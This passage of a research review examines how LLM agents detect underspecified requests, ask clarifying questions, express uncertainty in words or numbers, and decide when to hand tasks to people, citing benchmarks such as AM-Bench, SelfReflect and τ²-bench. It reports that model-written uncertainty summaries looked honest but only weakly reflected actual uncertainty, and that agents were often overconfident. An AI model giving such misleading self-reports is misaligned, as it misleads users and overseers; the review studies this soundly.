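Kirchhof and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current systems could not deal with underspecification, and relied on two older results. AmbigQA, a 2020 study by Sewon Min and co-authors, found ambiguities in 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark, put the best model it tested, GPT-3.5, at 57 percent accuracy in detecting ambiguous questions, where guessing gives 50 percent. Human annotators found 53 percent of its follow-up questions helpful. The GPT-3.5 figures are now out of date, but the AmbigQA figure is less dated because it describes how people write. The trained CIGAsk model asked a question on only 9.4 percent of a sample of the same Google queries. Li, Wu and Meng present this as restraint, but if half the queries are ambiguous, the model missed most of the ambiguous ones.

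Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, takes up the 2025 paper's proposal directly. Matsnev prompts the agent to give two numbers at each step: how sure it is of its next action, and how incomplete the user's request is. If the second number reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. Matsnev tested this with GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop), with half the tasks made vague on purpose. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which combines the share of vague tasks on which the agent asked with the share of its requests that were warranted.

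On the household tasks, average F1 was 0.68, which was 73 percent higher than with a single confidence score and 36 percent higher than with a version that also remembered its earlier scores. But an agent that asked every time would get about 0.67, so accuracy is a better measure here. The agents told vague tasks from complete ones in 68 percent of cases. On the shopping tasks, average F1 was only 0.46 and accuracy was 49 percent, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 asked for missing information on about one in ten of the vague shopping tasks.

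The extra number may also lower task success. Across five benchmarks, mean task success was 28.6 percent with the single score, 27.8 percent with memory and 27.0 percent with the separate request score. Matsnev attributes the drop to the longer prompt, which led agents to spend their reasoning on whether the request was complete and neglect the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, chance could also explain a drop of this size. Matsnev concludes that developers should train the distinction into models rather than prompt for it. Although Matsnev supports the 2025 paper, this conclusion is close to the opposing view.

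A much larger experiment shows that the harm depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3 in four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and memory), for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the results when the information was removed rather than blurred.

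| Task version | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agent's questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing. When context was missing, they also used 55 percent more tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), probably because they were comparing possible sources. When constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual but broke the unstated rules almost every time.

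Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. The estimate therefore assumes a perfect reply, and it is limited by how seldom agents asked. By this estimate, asking would let agents finish much of the work they had left undone but would prevent hardly any rule violations. A missing goal is easy to notice, but an unstated rule leaves no visible gap, and an agent that assigns no probability to a rule existing will calculate no benefit from asking about it. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three, so a low rate is not always due to the model.

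### When agents ask

How late an agent can usefully ask for missing information depends on the kind of task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld information from agents and supplied it at set points during the task. In one set of short tool-using tasks, agents that learned the goal 10 percent of the way through had a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, almost as high as when they knew it from the start. The chance fell to 50 percent when they learned the goal 30 percent of the way through, and to 39 percent when they learned it 70 percent of the way through, about the same as never learning it. Learning a missing input, such as which file to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway. In code repair, even late information helped.

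They then let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions in simulated office work, with 100 sessions per model and information missing from every request. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is odd because every request was incomplete. Their conclusion that models ask too late about goals is also weakly supported for these sessions, because even early information about the goal made no measurable difference in the office tasks.

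All three models have successors. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. Each agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help, and in a separate run answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on understanding and delivered working software for 67 percent of the projects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3 and 60 percent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0 and 63 percent. Current models can evidently ask useful questions when instructed to clarify, but the study did not test whether they would notice the gaps without that instruction, which is where the older models did worst.

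### What would settle the dispute

A direct test would compare three copies of one recent model. One would learn from a very large collection of well-conducted conversations, another would learn from rewards like those in CIGAsk, and the third would estimate the information gain of each question while talking to the user. Each copy would receive the same requests in four versions. One version would be complete, one would lack a fact that the user knows, one would lack a fact that the user does not know, and one would have the usual question answered earlier in the conversation. The users would have to be people, including novices, because simulated users do not lose patience.

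If the imitating copy completed as many tasks as the other two, with as few needless questions, even in fields outside its training data, the opposing view would be right and the remaining work would mostly be collecting data. If it kept asking for information users had already given and the rewarded copy did not, imitation would not be enough, but training still would be. Only clearly better results from the third copy would show that agents need to estimate their uncertainty during the conversation.

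## Whether to explain the remaining uncertainty in words or give a number

An agent that has asked good questions may still be unsure of its answer. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) want it to tell the user which answers compete, why it cannot choose between them and what would settle the question. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the main city of France?" to compare ways of answering. Its example model mostly answers Paris when sampled many times, but sometimes Marseille or Toulouse. The replies in the table below adapt this example, and the last row adds the reason and the follow-up question that the 2025 paper calls for.

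| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | Paris. |
| Percentage | Paris (75%). |
| Hedging word | It is very likely Paris. |
| Summary of possible answers | Probably Paris (75%), but Marseille and Toulouse are possible. |
| Full explanation | Paris, if you mean the capital, as most people do. If you mean the main port, it is Marseille. Which do you mean? |

A user who sees only the percentage knows that the answer may be wrong, but not whether the doubt is about the facts or about what the question means. The full explanation makes this clear, and the user can remove the doubt with a one-word reply.

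Such a list resembles a prediction set in conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. Kirchhof and colleagues want the list to be as short as possible while covering every likely answer. It should also contain the answers this model would give, not a stock list learned from similar questions.

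Hedging words work only if the model and the user mean the same thing by "perhaps". A review, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), found that the uncertainty models express in words varies greatly with the topic and the conversation, and is inconsistently calibrated. The effect on people also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), the risk that a user relies on a confidently worded wrong answer from GPT-4o was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. An agent that speaks could also use its tone of voice, which the position paper calls a promising way to convey doubt subtly, though it offers no evidence that listeners would understand it correctly.

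### Scoring a summary

When the 2025 paper first appeared, researchers had no good way to check whether a worded summary matched a model's answer distribution, meaning the range of answers it would give if sampled many times. The SelfReflect metric, presented at ICLR 2026, does this in five steps:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question from the model under test.
2. Take the summary that is to be scored.
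3. Sample one more answer and remove a word from it.
4. Ask a second model, the judge, to guess the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
5. Measure how far apart the judge's two sets of probabilities are.

The idea behind this is that a perfect summary $S$ tells a reader as much about the model's next answer $B$ as the sampled answers $A$ do:

$$I(S;B) = I(A;B).$$

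If so, the judge should guess the same words in both cases. The score is the average distance between the guesses,

$$\text{SelfReflect} = \mathbb{E}\left[W_1\big(p_J(B_i \mid q, S, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid q, A, B_{-i})\big)\right],$$

where $q$ is the question, $B_i$ the missing word, $B_{-i}$ the rest of the answer and $p_J$ the judge's probabilities. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Lower scores are better.

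In one example, a model asked for Australia's first prime minister usually answers Edmund Barton, but sometimes "Edmund Deakin", a garbled version of his successor's name. The judge then predicts the surname removed from a new answer. It gives Barton 70 percent and Deakin 28 percent after reading the summary, and 78 and 18 percent after reading the samples. If any two different words count as equally far apart, the distance between the two predictions is 0.10, because a tenth of the probability has to move to make them match. The benchmark repeats this for 50 new answers per question, and for every word in them except common ones such as "the".

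Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues checked the SelfReflect metric in three ways. First, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write good and flawed summaries for 3,000 questions. SelfReflect ranked the good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8 percent of pairs, and above one that was accurate but left out some possibilities or details in 93.2 percent. A language model asked directly to rate the summaries chose correctly in 47.3 percent of the pairs with omissions, about the same as guessing. SelfReflect was less reliable at separating summaries that gave likelihoods from those that didn't. It ranked a summary with percentages above a plain list of options in 80.1 percent of pairs, and one with worded likelihoods above a plain list in 72.8 percent.

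The second check used multiple-choice questions, which let one calculate the true distance between the stated and actual percentages. The direct rating did better on single questions, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.65 for SelfReflect, but both ranked the kinds of summary perfectly when averaged over all questions. In the third check, people chose the better of two summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.69, and individual people's agreement with each other was 0.72.

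The metric covers only part of the 2025 proposal. A summary scores well if it includes the right possibilities in the right proportions, but giving a reason for the uncertainty or asking a question that would resolve it doesn't raise the score. Length doesn't affect the score either, so pasting in all 50 answers would probably score very well.

### Models cannot yet describe their own answers

The researchers then tested 20 models. They compared a bare answer with a summary written on request, a summary written after reasoning about the options, and a summary written after the model had seen 20 of its own sampled answers. These are some of the scores, in thousandths:

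| Model | Bare answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | Sampling, then summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 96 | 101 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking for a summary generally made the results worse or had no effect. A few of the smaller models improved, but by no more than 2 points. The four models trained specifically to reason did no better. Further training on 10,000 good summaries helped one model with the questions it had trained on but not with new ones, so it had apparently memorised the summaries.

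The bare answer is hard to improve on partly because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so for half of the questions, and for those the bare answer is the ideal summary. When the model reasoned first, its summaries offered several options in 85 percent of the cases where its sampled answers differed, but also in about two thirds of the cases where they all agreed. The summaries looked like honest accounts of uncertainty but only weakly reflected the model's actual uncertainty.

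Sampling answers and then summarising them beat the bare answer for 19 of the 20 models, and about matched people who summarised the same kind of samples. The models can evidently write such summaries when given their own answers, but they lack access to the distribution without sampling it. With 20 samples, a reply took 4.5 seconds instead of 1.6. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

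### Faithful and wrong

A summary can describe a model's answers perfectly even when all of them are false. If a model answered "Toulouse" 50 times out of 50, the summary "It is Toulouse" would get an excellent SelfReflect score even if Toulouse were wrong.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper at ICML 2026, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue mainly that the usual methods measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is correct. Semantic entropy, for example, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If a model repeats the same mistake in every sample, there is only one group and the entropy is zero. Asking the model whether its answer is true has the same problem, they say, because its reply depends on the same internal beliefs. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks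 Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about stated confidence.

The methods also give conflicting results. Chen and colleagues compared the 10 percent of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain for one model. Only 8 percent of the questions in either the semantic entropy group or the model's self-assessment group were in both groups. A percentage beside an answer therefore depends heavily on the method used.

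They list SelfReflect among the methods that rely on a model's stated confidence, but it fits poorly there because it scores summaries against samples and does not itself estimate whether an answer is right. The deeper objection still applies, since the samples are its only standard. Its developers accept this and say they deliberately measure a model's subjective uncertainty. They expect the gap to shrink as larger models approximate their training data better. Chen and colleagues doubt that scale will help, because later training on human preferences rewards an authoritative tone and pushes probabilities away from the true ones. Better approximation would also not correct errors in the training data.

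Given this objection, SelfReflect can still test whether a model reports its beliefs honestly, but not whether those beliefs are reliable. An agent needs both honesty and reliability, because a user can be misled by an accurate report of badly calibrated beliefs or by a distorted report of well-calibrated ones. The objection is not a reason to prefer numbers to words. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend training models to introduce claims with phrases that match how likely the claims are to be true, and checking individual claims against outside sources.

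### Numbers for programs

Those who hold the opposing view want agents to state their uncertainty as a number. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this when the recipient is another program, because a program can compare 0.62 with a threshold directly but would first have to interpret a paragraph about competing possibilities. They expect agents to use both forms, giving text to people and numbers to other programs.

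That concession is only useful if the numbers are informative. The usual test is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For an agent, it is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{success}} > c_{\text{failure}}),$$

with ties counted as half. The results of Oh and colleagues on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench therefore run from slightly worse than a coin flip (0.47) to right about two times in three (0.69). The best result came from GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks, and the worst from the probabilities that Kimi-K2.5 assigned to its own words on retail tasks. Many leading models do not reveal such probabilities at all.

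Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, made a broader comparison, using five mostly small models on τ²-bench and a second tool-use benchmark. They ran each task once, then three more times, and measured how far the runs agreed. The table shows the AUROC of the best method of each type, averaged over the combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates all the figures.

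| Signal | Average AUROC | Extra cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the agent's words | 0.63 | None |
| The agent's assessment of its own run | 0.69 | One model call |
| Agreement between the final messages of repeated runs | 0.60 | Three more runs |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | 0.71 | Three more runs |
| Agreement between outcomes, as judged by another model | 0.69 | Three more runs and three model calls |

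Agreement between runs was often the strongest signal, but no signal was reliable everywhere. Agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 11 percent of those telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness, but here it appears in an agent that takes actions instead of only answering questions. Word probabilities were even more erratic. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, one score based on them had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when only the first turn was used. The samples were small, and many differences between methods could be due to chance.

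Repeating a run is also impossible in some deployments. Lin and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent a message or deleted a file, the situation has changed, so a second run no longer measures the same thing.

### When to hand a task to a person

Suppose a wrong booking costs 200 euros and a check by an employee costs 10. If the check catches every error, the agent should hand over the booking whenever the probability of failure exceeds

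$$\frac{10}{200} = 5\%.$$

This rule requires the agent to be calibrated as well as good at ranking runs. When it reports 95 percent confidence before a booking goes through, it must be right about 95 percent of the time.

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident by 12 percentage points during the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 points during the last ten. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A simple formula based only on the number of steps taken reached 0.76, because failing runs tend to be longer. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence scored 0.29, which means it tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

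The results were different for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, on short research questions. Its confidence ranked successes above failures better than the step count did, but it was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on. A developer can correct such figures using past runs, but this only improves their calibration. For Llama, the correction improved calibration by giving almost every run the same probability, which does little to distinguish successes from failures.

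A warning also has to come before failure is obvious, because by then a person can't do much about it. When the two smaller models made their first mistake on the household tasks, each model's average confidence in the action it was taking was about 85 percent. They often undid the damage, but then finished the task at most one time in ten because they had used up too many steps.

Developers should therefore test any confidence threshold on their own model and tasks, separately for early and late steps, and compare it with a simple step count. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that relying on an untested score can give false assurance and allow harmful actions. They calculated their scores only after each run had ended, so their results do not show that stopping a run midway would have helped. Lin and colleagues add that a person should step in only where the improvement in the outcome would outweigh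 the drawbacks of intervening, so the risk of failure alone is not enough to decide on a hand-off. If an action is irreversible and no tested score exists, requiring approval for that type of action is safer than relying on the agent's confidence. Leaving the agent to ask for help on its own is not an adequate substitute, because GPT-5.1 seldom asked about Matsnev's vague shopping tasks.

### What people do with stated uncertainty

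Kirchhof and colleagues expect an explanation of the uncertainty in words to help users more than a number, because users may blindly trust an answer with a high percentage. They cite only remarks by users in an earlier study as evidence for this. Later experiments partly support their view.

Verbal hedging can help people judge a model's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that users overestimate the accuracy of ordinary explanations, and that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence reduces the overestimation.

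The quality of the hedges matters a great deal. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) showed 210 people exchanges about placing puzzle pieces and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the last move was correct. With generic messages, they rated right and wrong moves the same. With more descriptive messages, they rated right moves 16.8 points higher than wrong ones. Adding hedges raised the difference to 27.7 points, about the same as when people could see the board, but when the hedges were the worker's own, it was only 8.8 points. Much of the benefit came from describing the move. The rest depended on hedging in the right places, which the SelfReflect results suggest models do badly.

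Explaining the reasons for doubt has less support. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave people an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively, and their reported reliance on the AI also did not differ. The AI's level of certainty, however, affected their confidence. These measures do not show whether people made better decisions, but they give no sign that explaining the uncertainty changed how people used the AI's advice.

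Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they were more confident but were right 48.8 percent of the time. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations raised confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, and *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found that signs of certainty in a model's displayed reasoning raised trust.

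Detail about uncertainty may even discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on single tokens, on the relations within an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Marks on relations led them to click fewer links and search the web less. People seem to have used the marks as a substitute for looking things up, which is dangerous when the model is consistently wrong.

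### What would settle the dispute

None of these experiments compares a percentage with the full explanation that the 2025 paper proposes. To test this, researchers could give people the same answers in the five forms from the start of this section, with the texts padded to similar lengths so that length alone could not raise confidence. Some answers should be mistakes that the model makes every time, and participants should be able to check other sources or reply to the agent. Researchers would measure how often participants make the right decision and how long they take. If people with the full explanation did no better than people with the percentage, the results would not support using words, even in conversation. If they did better only on ambiguous questions, the benefit would come from the follow-up question rather than from the explanation of the uncertainty.

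Programs may not need a separate number. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues note that one can turn an accurate summary of a model's answers back into a numerical score. Researchers could test whether this is enough by deriving such a score at each step of an agent's run and comparing it with directly estimated confidence and with a step count, using each to decide when a person takes over. The best signal would prevent the greatest number of serious failures for a given number of hand-offs.
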